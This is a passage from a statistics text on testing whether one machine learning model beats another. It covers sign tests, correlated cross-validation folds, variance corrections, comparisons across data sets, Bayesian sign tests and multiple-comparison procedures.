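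Analysts usually don't go on to use any of the K pairs. Instead, they refit the chosen model on all the data, and cross-validation never tests that final model. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) prove in *Cross-validation* that, for linear regression fitted by least squares with normal noise, the cross-validated error and the final model's true error are independent given the predictor variables. A low cross-validated error is therefore no evidence that this particular fit turned out better than usual. It is better evidence about the average error of models fitted to other data sets from the same source.

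The answers can differ for the same data. In the example with win probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the ten training sets share most of their cases, so A might have the higher win probability in all ten pairs. With 210 cases in ten folds, a sign test on the total count would then reject about as often as it does with a single split. Although correct for those ten pairs, a rejection would be a false positive if taken as a result about the procedures.

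### Counting by case or by fold

After cross-validation, the analyst can count wins by case or by fold. If model A wins 62 of 100 cases and has the lower average loss in seven of ten folds, counting by case gives a p-value of 0.021 and counting by fold gives 0.34.

Much of the gap comes from having fewer observations, but the two counts also have different null hypotheses. Fold averages include the size of each win or loss, which a count by case ignores. The earlier overconfident forecast of 0.99, which wins 90% of cases under log loss, has a lower average loss than its rival in only 35% of folds with ten cases and in under 1% of folds with 100 cases. As folds get larger, counting fold wins becomes a test of which model has the lower mean loss for most training sets.

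A count of wins by fold doesn't measure how badly a model loses a fold. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. With 3,000 training reviews, BERT was slightly more accurate on average, but it scored higher on a single random split in only 24% of 50 runs. XLM-RoBERTa usually won, but its training sometimes failed and left it with very low accuracy. When accuracy was averaged over 20 splits, BERT came first in 56% of runs. A count of wins by split would tend to favour XLM-RoBERTa, which is the better choice only for someone who can detect a failed training run and repeat it.

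Counting wins by fold does not make the observations independent either. In the earlier example, all ten pairs give A a 60% chance of winning each case. If every margin is the same size and each fold has 21 cases, A has the lower average loss in about 83% of folds and wins at least nine of the ten folds about 46% of the time. An analyst comparing two equally good procedures would therefore still get a false positive in nearly half of such studies.

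Williams notes that in 1997 Steven Salzberg recommended K-fold cross-validation followed by a sign test or McNemar's test. This gives a reasonable approximate test for the average of the K fitted pairs of models, if those pairs are stable. As a test of the training procedures, it leaves out the variation between training sets.

### Repeating cross-validation

The result of cross-validation depends partly on which cases fall in which fold. One random partition might give A nine wins out of ten, which is significant, and another only seven, which is not. Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, call a test poorly replicable if its outcome depends strongly on the partition, and argue that analysts should judge tests by replicability as well as by size and power.

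An analyst can get more folds by repeating the whole procedure with new partitions, but this adds no new cases. Suppose A wins seven of ten folds in the first run and 65 of 100 over all ten runs. The p-value for the first run is 0.34. If the analyst treats the 100 folds as independent, the p-value falls to about 0.0035, and more repetitions could lower it further.

The same thing happens with a count by case. If A wins 54 of 100 cases, the p-value is 0.48. If each case has the same winner in all ten runs, counting every run gives A 540 wins out of 1,000 and a p-value of 0.012.

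Repetition does have a proper use. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, divide the variance of a cross-validated average into sampling variance, which comes from the data that the analyst happened to collect, and split noise, which comes from the random partition. For $R$ independent repeats of K-fold cross-validation,

$$\text{variance}=\text{sampling variance}+\frac{\text{split noise of one run}}{R}.$$

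More repeats shrink the noise from random splits towards zero but leave the sampling variance unchanged, so the spread of results across repeats is not a valid standard error. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial for biomedical researchers, explains that repeated partitions of one data set do not show how much the result would vary across fresh data sets.

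An analyst who wants to count wins after repeating cross-validation should average each case's loss difference over the repeats, then take one sign per case. The 100 cases then still give 100 signs, and the result depends less on any one partition, although the signs remain dependent.

T-tests have the same problem. Dietterich (1998) measured how often five tests detected a difference that did not exist. A t-test on several random splits did so often enough that Dietterich advised never using it, and a t-test on ten-fold cross-validation did so somewhat more often than it should. *Choosing Learning Algorithms Using Sign Tests with High Replicability* (2003) examines sign tests for small data sets because using the same data repeatedly violates the assumptions of standard tests.

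### Why one run cannot reveal its own variance

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, prove that no estimator of the variance of a K-fold cross-validation result is unbiased for every possible distribution of the data. This limits how well one can correct for the correlation that cross-validation creates by estimating it and widening the standard error.

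A short calculation shows where the difficulty lies. Let $n$ be the number of cases and $m$ the number in each fold. Let $v$ be the variance of one held-out loss difference, $c_1$ the covariance between two differences in the same fold, and $c_2$ the covariance between two in different folds. Adding up all the variances and covariances gives the variance of the overall average:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\frac1n\,v+\frac{m-1}{n}\,c_1+\frac{n-m}{n}\,c_2.$$

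With 100 cases in ten folds, the variance is $0.01v+0.09c_1+0.90c_2$. If the covariances are each 1% of $v$, they roughly double the variance, and a test that ignores them rejects a true null hypothesis about 16% of the time at a nominal 5% level.

To estimate $v$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ from one run, the analyst can average the squares of the differences, their products within folds and their products between folds. But each average contains $\mu^2$, the square of the unknown true mean. In a weighted sum of the three, $\mu^2$ cancels only if the weights add up to zero, and in the formula they add up to one. The analyst therefore can't tell an influence that moves every fold in the same direction from a different true mean.

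In the 2003 conference version of their paper, Bengio and Grandvalet report numerical experiments confirming that simple estimators can grossly underestimate the variance. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 cases and 1,000 predictors, only four of which mattered. Intervals for a single model's error that were meant to miss the true value 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Comparisons may behave better, because pairing removes some of the shared variation. Bates and colleagues cite work showing that comparing two models by cross-validation is, in some sense, easier than estimating the error of one.

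### The Nadeau-Bengio correction

Since the data cannot supply the correlation, Nadeau and Bengio proposed assuming a value for it. An analyst makes $J$ random splits into $n_{\text{train}}$ training cases and $n_{\text{test}}$ test cases, and records the difference in average loss on each. Nadeau and Bengio assume that the correlation between any two of these $J$ differences equals the share of cases in the test set,

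$$\rho=\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}+n_{\text{test}}}.$$

If each difference has variance $\sigma^2$, their mean has variance $\sigma^2\big(\rho+(1-\rho)/J\big)$. The correlation also makes the differences more alike, so their sample variance $s^2$ averages only $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Dividing one expression by the other gives a corrected variance of $s^2\big(1/J+\rho/(1-\rho)\big)$, and $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is the ratio of test cases to training cases. The corrected statistic is therefore

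$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s\sqrt{\dfrac1J+\dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}},$$

which the analyst compares with Student's t distribution with $J-1$ degrees of freedom.

Take five repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, which give 50 differences. Their mean is 0.025, their standard deviation is 0.040, and the ratio of test to training cases is 1/9. The ordinary paired t-test gives $t=4.42$ and a p-value of about 0.00005. The correction reduces $t$ to 1.73 and raises the p-value to 0.09. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, more repeats would have very different effects on the two tests:

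| Differences | Ordinary $t$ | Corrected $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.98 | 1.36 |
| 50 | 4.42 | 1.73 |
| 200 | 8.84 | 1.83 |
| No limit | grows forever | 1.88 |

The corrected statistic never reaches 1.96, so no amount of repetition would make this result significant at the two-sided 5% level.

The corrected test is usually conservative. Eve and colleagues applied it to three neural networks that detect cancer in images of lymph-node tissue, whose true ranking they knew from a much larger set of images. In nine of the 14 comparisons with a real difference, the corrected test on 20 splits did not find the difference in any of 50 runs. Its highest power in any comparison was 32%. Ranking the networks by their average over the 20 splits was much more reliable than the test. With the most training data, 640 images, the average ranked the weakest network below both of the others in every run.

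The low power follows from the formula. Eve and colleagues used one test case for every four training cases, so with 20 splits the mean difference had to exceed 1.15 standard deviations to be significant. If the differences are normally distributed, a model with an advantage of that size wins about 87% of splits.

The assumed correlation can also be wrong. O'Connell and Speiser show that in large samples the correction is exact only if two effects of the training data balance. The first is how much a training case changes the models' expected loss. The second is how that change is related to the loss on the same case when the analyst holds it out. If these effects don't balance, the corrected variance may be too high or too low.

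### Why the correction does not transfer to signs

An analyst cannot put the ratio of test to training cases into the sign test unchanged. That ratio partly makes up for a sample variance that is too small, but the sign test does not estimate a variance, because a sign scored as 1 or −1 has a variance of exactly 1 under the null hypothesis. Signs are also usually less correlated than the loss differences they come from.

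One can build a rough equivalent. With ten folds, $\rho$ is 0.1. If the differences are jointly normal with mean zero, the arcsine formula gives a correlation of 0.064 between their signs. For 100 folds from ten repeats, the variance of the count is 7.3 times as large as under independence, which raises the standard deviation from 5 to 13.5. The 65 wins out of 100 then give a p-value of about 0.28, close to the 0.34 from the first run alone.

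This is a useful check on an impressive-looking count, but not a proper test. It assumes every pair of folds has the same correlation, but in repeated cross-validation, two folds from the same run share no test cases, while two ten-case folds from different runs share one on average. The arcsine formula may also be wrong for skewed differences, such as those from a model that usually wins narrowly and occasionally loses badly.

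### A limit theorem and its stability condition

Under some conditions, the analyst can treat held-out results as if they were independent. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, examine a central limit theorem that they proved with another colleague in 2020. Let $\bar d$ be the average of all $n$ held-out loss differences, and let $D$ be the average expected loss difference of the K fitted pairs on new cases. The theorem says that

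$$\frac{\sqrt n\,(\bar d-D)}{\sigma}$$

approaches a standard normal distribution as the data set grows, and that the analyst can estimate $\sigma$ from the spread of the differences within folds. The resulting confidence interval is for the average of the K fitted pairs, not for the training procedures in general.

The theorem requires the comparison to be stable. Imagine replacing one training case with a fresh one and refitting both models. The loss difference on a given test case will change a little. Subtract the change in the average over all test cases, square what is left, and call its expected value $\gamma$. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the loss difference across test cases, after averaging over training sets. The relative stability is

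$$r=\frac{n_{\text{train}}\,\gamma}{\sigma^2},$$

and it must shrink to zero as the data set grows. In plain terms, the combined influence of the individual training cases must be small compared with the ordinary variation between test cases.

The condition is often easy to meet for a single model, since its losses vary a lot from case to case. It is harder to meet when comparing similar models, because $\sigma^2$ also shrinks as their forecasts converge.

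Bayle and colleagues prove that the condition can fail for the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. They show that the comparison between two Lasso fits with slightly different penalties is unstable, even though each fit is stable and the data are well behaved, with independent normal predictors, normal noise and a truly linear relationship.

The cause is the coefficients whose true value is zero. Their estimates lie close to the point where the penalty removes them, so changing one training case can add or drop a coefficient. This barely affects the accuracy of either model, but the difference between the two models is also tiny and depends heavily on which coefficients are included.

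Their simulations used ten predictors, six of which had a true coefficient of zero, and noise with a standard deviation of 10. They ran ten-fold cross-validation on data sets of 100 to 100,000 cases. The penalty was $\sqrt{n}$ for one model and $\sqrt{n}+1$ for the other, where $n$ here is the number of training cases. The next table gives the rates they observed for soft-thresholding, which is similar to the Lasso but easier to analyse, and for ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero.

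| Comparison or model | $\sigma^2$ | $\gamma$ | Relative stability $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One soft-thresholding model | constant | $1/n^2$ | falls like $1/n$ |
| Two soft-thresholding models | $1/n^2$ | $1/(n^2\sqrt n)$ | grows like $\sqrt n$ |
| Two ridge models | $1/n^2$ | $1/n^4$ | falls like $1/n$ |

As the training set grew from 900 to 90,000 cases, $r$ fell by a factor of about 100 for a single soft-thresholding model but rose about tenfold for the comparison, so more data made the problem worse. The confidence intervals for the comparison were much too narrow and often missed the true difference, while those for a single model were accurate. The Lasso behaved the same way, even when its penalty was chosen by a separate cross-validation within each training set.

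By the paper's formulas, with 900 training cases, one model's squared error has a standard deviation of about 141 across test cases, but the difference between the two models' squared errors has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of only about 0.04. A disturbance too small to notice in either model's loss can therefore easily outweigh the difference between them.

Bayle and colleagues offer an interval for the difference in loss that remains valid if each model is stable by itself. The analyst calculates a 97.5% interval for each model's loss. The lower limit for the difference is the first model's lower limit minus the second's upper limit, and the upper limit is the first model's upper limit minus the second's lower limit. But this method loses the benefit of pairing. With 1,000 cases from the simulation, the interval for the difference would extend about 20 on either side of its center, when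 each model's mean squared error is only about 100.

Ridge comparisons did meet the stability condition, as did soft-thresholding comparisons when none of the true coefficients was zero. Bayle and colleagues leave open whether instability always makes the intervals invalid. An analyst should be most suspicious when the two models are nearly the same, for example when they differ only in the setting of one tuning parameter.

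### How much cross-validation reduces variance

None of this means that cross-validation is a poor way to estimate performance. Many textbooks warn that using more folds raises the variance, because the training sets overlap more. O'Connell and Speiser show that this is misleading. In large samples, under conditions that many common models meet, the variance of a K-fold average is approximately

$$\frac{V+T+2C}{n},$$

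whatever the number of folds. $V$ is the variance of a case's expected loss when the analyst holds it out. $T$ is the variance of a case's effect on the expected loss of the models it trains. $C$ is the covariance between these two influences of the same case.

The usual standard error estimates only $V$. The other two terms, $T$ and $2C$, vanish if the analyst scores a model with the loss it was trained to minimise, because a small change in the fitted parameters then barely affects the expected loss. With a different loss, they may not vanish. In a simulation that scored a smoothing method with the Brier score, $T+2C$ made up 45% of the main part of the variance. A nominal 95% interval based on $V$ alone would then contain the procedure's true expected score only about 85% of the time.

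Eve and colleagues measured how much precision repeated random splits add. Their measure, the sample gain, is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give equally precise results. After 200 splits of simulated data with 1,000 training cases, the gain was about 5 for ridge regression, 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a regression on randomly chosen features. On real images and text, it reached about 11 after 20 splits.

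Under the correlation that Nadeau and Bengio assumed, a test share of 20% would limit the reduction in variance to a factor of 5. The larger gains suggest that the assumed correlation is too high for models that change a lot from one fit to the next, since their errors partly cancel when averaged over many fits. The comparison is not exact, because the sample gain leaves out the variance due to differences in true accuracy between the fitted models, which matters when comparing training procedures.

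Even the largest gains fall far short of the number of splits. Two hundred splits that give as much information as 15 test sets are well worth running, but entering them into a binomial formula as 200 independent results greatly exaggerates the evidence.

### What carries over to signs

Most of these results concern average losses, but the central limit theorem applies to any numerical score, including one that gives 1 for a win and −1 for a defeat. If the signs meet the stability condition, the ordinary standard error is right in large samples and gives an interval for the average win probability of the K fitted pairs. The binomial p-value is then approximately valid for that average, but no longer exact.

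Bayle and colleagues' theorems about the Lasso concern squared error, but a rough calculation suggests that signs would also fail the condition. Replacing one training case moves a coefficient across the threshold with probability about $1/\sqrt n$. When that happens, the winner changes on a fixed share of test cases, however similar the two forecasts are, because the sign ignores the size of the margin. So $\gamma$ falls like $1/\sqrt n$, while $\sigma^2$ stays constant instead of becoming tiny as it does with squared error, and $r$ again grows like $\sqrt n$.

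The sign test has a further problem when it is used to compare training procedures, because training minimises a model's expected loss and does not maximise its probability of beating a particular rival. Small changes in the fitted parameters can therefore change the win probability even when they barely affect the expected loss, so $T$ and $C$ matter more often for signs than for average losses.

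Cross-validation can make the test too strict as well as too lenient. Suppose outcomes come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Model A forecasts 0.5 more than the average of its training cases, and model B always forecasts −0.5. By symmetry, A wins half the time on average over all training sets. A high outcome is a win for A when it is held out, but in training it raises A's forecast and makes A slightly less likely to win the other cases. These effects partly cancel, so A's count of wins varies less than it would if the cases were independent. With 100 cases, its standard deviation is about 3.6 instead of 5, and the sign test rejects only about 0.4% of the time instead of 3.5%. In the earlier coin-tossing example, it rejected 11.5% of the time. Nobody has found a general correction that works for both examples.

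Bengio and Grandvalet's argument changes slightly for signs because the null hypothesis fixes their mean at zero. If the null hypothesis is true, the square of the signs' average is therefore an unbiased estimate of that average's variance. But this estimate doesn't help to test the hypothesis, because dividing the average by the estimate's square root always gives 1 or −1.

An analyst can get an exact sign test for training procedures by dividing the data into separate blocks and using each block for one complete experiment. For example, 1,000 independent cases could be split into ten blocks of 100, each with 80 training cases and 20 test cases. No case appears in two blocks, so the ten results are independent. Williams describes independent training sets as the statistical ideal, but warns that they may have to be very small.

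The answer also applies only to training sets of that size. In Eve and colleagues' experiments with tissue images, the network DenseNet121 was significantly more accurate than MobileNetV2 with 24 training images but significantly less accurate with 240. An analyst who plans to train on 900 cases may therefore learn little from ten valid experiments that each train on 80.

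## Counting wins across separate groups or data sets

An analyst can count each cluster as a single win, where the clusters may be hospitals, countries or seasons, or unrelated data sets on which a researcher compares two training procedures. Correlation within a cluster then no longer matters, but the wins may still depend on one another if the clusters share outside influences or the models share training data.

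### Holding out one group at a time

In leave-one-group-out validation, the analyst trains both models on every group except one and compares their average losses on that group, repeating this for every group. Ten hospitals therefore give ten results to count in the sign test. The design suits models meant for use in hospitals that supplied no training data. If the analyst split the patients at random, every hospital would have patients in both the training and test sets, and a model could score well by learning the quirks of each hospital's equipment. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which are only 30 independent units if the model is meant for new people.

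Test groups such as hospitals in different cities are often nearly independent, but a recession can favour the same model in many countries at once. With 20 countries, a correlation of just 0.1 between the signs raises the sign test's false-rejection rate from 4% to about 25%.

The training sets overlap even if the test groups are independent. With ten hospitals, any two training sets share eight of their nine hospitals. Suppose one hospital recorded blood glucose in the wrong units, and model B uses glucose while model A doesn't. The faulty records spoil B's training in nine folds. In the tenth, B trains on correct records but makes bad forecasts for that hospital's patients. If A wins all ten folds, the p-value is 0.002 even though one hospital's mistake caused every win.

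To avoid the overlap, the analyst can fit both models once on other data and then score them in each hospital. The wins are then independent if the hospitals are, but the result applies only to those two fitted models.

### Training afresh on separate data sets

Independence is most plausible when the analyst trains both models from scratch on each of several unrelated data sets, because no case then influences more than one win. Demšar notes that cross-validation within each data set is safe. It only estimates how well each model does on that data set, and the overlap between folds doesn't link the data sets.

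Noisy loss estimates reduce the sign test's power. Suppose model A is better on 80% of data sets, but noise reverses the apparent winner a fifth of the time. A then wins on only 68% of data sets, and with 20 data sets the test's power falls from 80% to 34%.

Data sets with different names may still be related. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, compared naive Bayes, a simple classifier, with a refinement called AODE on 54 public data sets. AODE had the higher average accuracy on 44 data sets and naive Bayes on eight, with two ties, so the sign test's p-value is about 0.0000004. But the collection includes three data sets on solar flares, two on squash and three versions of an artificial task called the Monk's problems, and AODE won on all eight of these. Counting each family once leaves AODE with 39 wins out of 47, which is still very strong evidence of a difference.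 In a collection of 15 or 20 data sets, related ones could determine the result.

### Which population, and which weights

When each data set counts as one win for either model, the null hypothesis is that the models are equally likely to win on a new data set from the same population. Williams describes the data sets as random draws from a distribution over tasks. Real collections are rarely random samples, because researchers tend to use whatever is public and convenient. A model's 20 wins on small medical tables are therefore poor evidence that it would win on satellite images.

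A researcher may instead care only about the data sets at hand. A Bayesian method from 2012 estimates the probability that A is more accurate on more than half of them. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues object in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) that the method's conclusions don't extend to the population the data sets came from.

The count gives every group the same weight, whatever its size. If the groups are hospitals, this is right for predicting which model will do better in the next hospital, but not for predicting which will do better for the next patient. If model A wins in nine hospitals with 100 patients each and loses to model B in one with 5,000, a randomly chosen patient probably comes from the hospital where B is better.

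Small groups also give less reliable winners. Suppose model A has a 55% chance of winning each case, and the model that wins more cases in a hospital wins that hospital. A wins a hospital with 25 cases about 69% of the time and one with 2,500 cases almost always, but the sign test gives the two results equal weight.

### Demšar's advice and its evidence

In 2006 Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two models across data sets, and called the sign test "too weak to be generally useful". The paired t-test is suitable only if the differences between the models are comparable across data sets, and either the differences are normally distributed or there are about 30 or more data sets. The Wilcoxon test requires only the assumption that larger differences should count for more. The sign test doesn't require even this assumption, which Demšar acknowledges as an advantage.

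In the earlier comparison of two versions of C4.5, the sign test gave a p-value of 0.039 with the ties dropped. Taking the margins into account strengthens the evidence, because the tuned version's wins were mostly larger than its defeats. Demšar's rank sums of 93 and 12 give a p-value of about 0.011 by the normal approximation.

For broader evidence, Demšar compared seven classifiers, which make 21 pairs, using 40 real data sets. For each pair, Demšar drew ten data sets at random 1,000 times and ran the tests on each draw. The draws deliberately favoured one classifier, to imitate a researcher who chooses data sets that suit a new method. If $d_i$ is that classifier's advantage in accuracy on data set $i$, the chance of drawing the data set was proportional to

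$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-15d_i}}.$$

A data set on which the favoured classifier was five percentage points better therefore had about twice the weight of one on which it was five points worse. Averaged over the 21 pairs, the rejection rates at the 5% level were:

| Test | Average rejection rate |
|---|---|
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 63% |
| Paired t-test | 36% |
| Sign test | 31% |

The sign test's low rejection rate is expected with only ten data sets. The Wilcoxon test's large lead over the t-test is more surprising, and Demšar suspects outliers or other violations of the t-test's assumptions. These rates are not quite power, because Demšar didn't measure false rejections, arguing that whether a test should reject depends on which kind of difference the researcher cares about. Some of the Wilcoxon test's rejections may also reflect asymmetry in the differences.

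Demšar also criticised the common practice of counting only the wins that are statistically significant on their own data set. Between 4% and 16% of the relevant papers at a leading machine learning conference did this in each year from 1999 to 2003. If A beat B on all of 1,000 data sets but never significantly, this method would count no wins for A, even though chance could not plausibly explain A's record.

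Ten years later Demšar co-wrote *Time for a Change*, which urges researchers to abandon null hypothesis tests, including the ones Demšar had recommended. One reason it gives is that a significant difference can be trivial. For example, the Wilcoxon test found a highly significant difference between two versions of a decision-tree program whose accuracies were practically the same.

### Differences too small to matter

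Two models are practically equivalent if the difference between them is too small to affect any decision. The analyst chooses a band around zero, from $-r$ to $r$, and treats the models as equivalent if their difference falls inside it. Benavoli and colleagues set $r$ to one percentage point of accuracy for classifiers. Corani and colleagues justify this partly by noting that changing conditions or unrepresentative training data can outweigh a small gain once a model is in use.

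A single width may not suit every data set. Williams notes that one extra percentage point of accuracy removes a fifth of the errors of a classifier that is 95% accurate, but matters much less for one that is 75% accurate.

In the comparison of AODE with naive Bayes, a band of one point greatly changes the count. AODE still wins far more often than it loses, with a lead of more than a point on 24 data sets against three for naive Bayes. But the other 27 differences fall inside the band, so the choice between the two hardly matters on half of the data sets.

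A band also distinguishes equivalence from a lack of evidence. *Statistical comparison of models using grid search*, an example in the documentation of the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, compares two classifiers on one small data set. The one-sided p-value is 0.23. A Bayesian analysis of the same results gives a 43% probability that the classifiers differ by less than 0.01 on the chosen score, 50% that the first is better by more than that, and 7% that it is worse by more than that. Equivalence is therefore plausible but far from established.

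### The Bayesian sign test

The Bayesian sign test counts three outcomes instead of two. Let $\theta_A$, $\theta_E$ and $\theta_B$ be the shares of data sets in the population on which A is better by more than the band, the models are equivalent, and B is better by more than the band. If the sample contains $n_A$, $n_E$ and $n_B$ data sets of each kind, then after seeing them

$$(\theta_A,\theta_E,\theta_B)\sim\text{Dirichlet}(n_A,\ n_E+s,\ n_B).$$

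A Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about shares that add up to one. The expected value of each share is its parameter divided by the sum of all three parameters. The prior, which represents the analyst's assumptions before seeing the data, is an imaginary observation inside the band with weight $s$. Benavoli and colleagues set $s=0.5$.

Suppose A wins 11 of 20 data sets by more than the band, B wins four, and five fall inside it. With $s=0.5$ the parameters are 11, 5.5 and 4:

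| Outcome | Data sets | Expected share | Probability that it is the most common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better | 11 | 0.537 | 0.90 |
| Equivalent | 5 | 0.268 | 0.08 |
| B better | 4 | 0.195 | 0.02 |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. There is a 90% probability that "A better" is the most common of the three outcomes in the population, but only a 54% probability that A will be better by more than the band on the next data set.

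Benavoli and colleagues suggest accepting a conclusion if its probability exceeds 95%, so they would make no decision here. That threshold is right if the penalty for a wrong decision is 20 times the penalty for making none. If it were only five times as large, the expected penalty for choosing A would be $0.10\times5=0.5$, compared with 1 for making no decision, and the analyst should choose A.

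The ordinary sign test has no band, so it also counts the signs of the five small differences. Its p-value could range from 0.012, if A was slightly ahead on all five, to 0.82, if B was. The Bayesian result doesn't depend on those five signs.

The prior has little influence in this example, since doubling its weight to $s=1$ lowers A's probability only from 0.90 to 0.88. The prior matters more in small samples. If A wins all five data sets, the probability for A is 0.99, although the ordinary two-sided test cannot reject with so few. The parameter for B is then zero, which rules out any data set in the population on which B is better by more than the band, and five results cannot justify that certainty. The Bayesian test also assumes independent data sets, so it does not correct for overlapping training data.

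For AODE and naive Bayes, the three counts give a probability of about 0.69 that equivalence is the most common outcome and 0.31 that "AODE better" is. Benavoli and colleagues used a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test, which gave probabilities of 0.90 for "AODE better" and 0.10 for equivalence. That test averages the differences from every pair of data sets and checks whether each average lies inside the band. AODE's largest win was by 17 points, so averaging it with a negligible difference still gives a result well outside the band. The sign version is the better guide to how often the choice between two models matters, but it doesn't measure how much the choice matters.

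### A hierarchical alternative

Neither Bayesian test accounts for differences in precision between data sets. Corani and colleagues do so with a hierarchical model. At its upper level, the true differences on the various data sets follow a Student's t distribution, whose heavy tails allow for a few unusual data sets. At the lower level, the cross-validation results for each data set scatter around its true difference, with a standard deviation specific to that data set and the correlation between folds that Nadeau and Bengio assumed.

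The model pulls each data set's estimated difference towards the overall average. In a simplified version, the estimate for data set $i$ is

$$w\,\bar d_i+(1-w)\,\bar d,\qquad w=\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_n^2},$$

where $\bar d_i$ is the average difference on that data set, $\bar d$ is the average over all data sets, $\sigma_0$ is the spread of the true differences, and $\sigma_n$ is the standard error within one data set. If the two are equal, a measured difference of four points becomes 2.5 when the overall average is one point. In simulations, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimates by about half with five data sets and by two-thirds with 50.

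Corani and colleagues also simulated classifiers with a typical difference of half a percentage point, inside their one-point band. With 50 data sets, the Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis of no difference about 25% of the time, which was strictly speaking correct because the difference wasn't zero. The hierarchical model identified the classifiers as equivalent about 40% of the time and never identified either one as better. But it detected real differences just outside the band less often than the Wilcoxon test. These simulations also suited the model, because the true differences followed a distribution that it includes as a special case.

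As Williams notes, a hierarchical model requires losses that are comparable across data sets. It would suit data from 20 hospitals that all forecast the same outcome. If the data sets instead cover rainfall, electricity demand and exchange rates, and an analyst cannot put the losses on a common scale, the analyst can still count how many data sets each model wins.

### Comparing many models

Ten models form $10\times9/2=45$ pairs. If all ten are equally good and each test has a size of exactly 5%, the expected number of false findings is $45\times0.05=2.25$, because expected values add even when the tests are dependent. The sign test's actual size is usually below 5%, so the expected number is about 1.9 with 20 data sets and 1.0 with ten.

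The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with $0.05/45$, or about 0.0011. Holm's method is never less powerful and gives the same guarantee. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $j$th with

$$\frac{\alpha}{m-j+1}.$$

The first p-value must be at most $\alpha/m$, the second at most $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on. The analyst stops at the first p-value above its threshold and rejects neither that hypothesis nor any after it.

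This keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below $\alpha$, however the tests depend on one another. Suppose $m_0$ of the null hypotheses are true. When the analyst first rejects one of them, all $m_0$ are still among the hypotheses remaining at that step, so its p-value must be at most $\alpha/m_0$. The probability that any of the $m_0$ p-values is that small is at most $m_0\times\alpha/m_0=\alpha$.

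The correction is severe for the sign test. With ten data sets, winning all ten gives a p-value of 0.00195, so none of the 45 comparisons can be significant. With 20 data sets, a model needs 18 wins for significance at the first step. Seventeen wins give a p-value of 0.0026, which is small enough only after 26 other rejections.

Demšar advises against testing every pair if the question is whether a new method beats the existing ones. Comparing one model with nine others takes nine tests, and 17 wins out of 20 are enough at the first step of Holm's procedure. In Demšar's example, four versions of C4.5 ran on 14 data sets. A test of all six pairs found no significant difference at the 5% level. When Demšar compared only the three tuned versions with the original, the p-values were 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. Holm's thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so two of the three differences were significant.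 Only one would have been significant with the Bonferroni correction, which uses 0.017 for all three tests.

Those p-values came from average ranks. Before comparing individual models, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks all the models on each data set and asks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. With only two models and no ties, the Friedman statistic is

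$$\frac{(K-n/2)^2}{n/4},$$

the square of the sign test's $z$ without the continuity correction. Demšar thus rejects the sign test for two models but recommends its natural extension for several. For researchers who do need every pair, García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, present more powerful procedures than those Demšar described.

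Some Bayesian analysts make no correction. Williams cites the argument that false rejections are a minor concern because two models are almost never exactly equal, and the scikit-learn example compares six pairs of models on this basis. But a Bayesian probability based on a weak prior can mislead an analyst who picks the most impressive of many results. Suppose an analyst with 20 data sets uses no band and gives the prior no weight. A model with 14 wins then has a 97% probability of being the more frequent winner. If ten models are equally good, about five of the 45 pairs will produce a result at least this lopsided by chance. A band reduces this number because many of the differences behind these results are too small to count.
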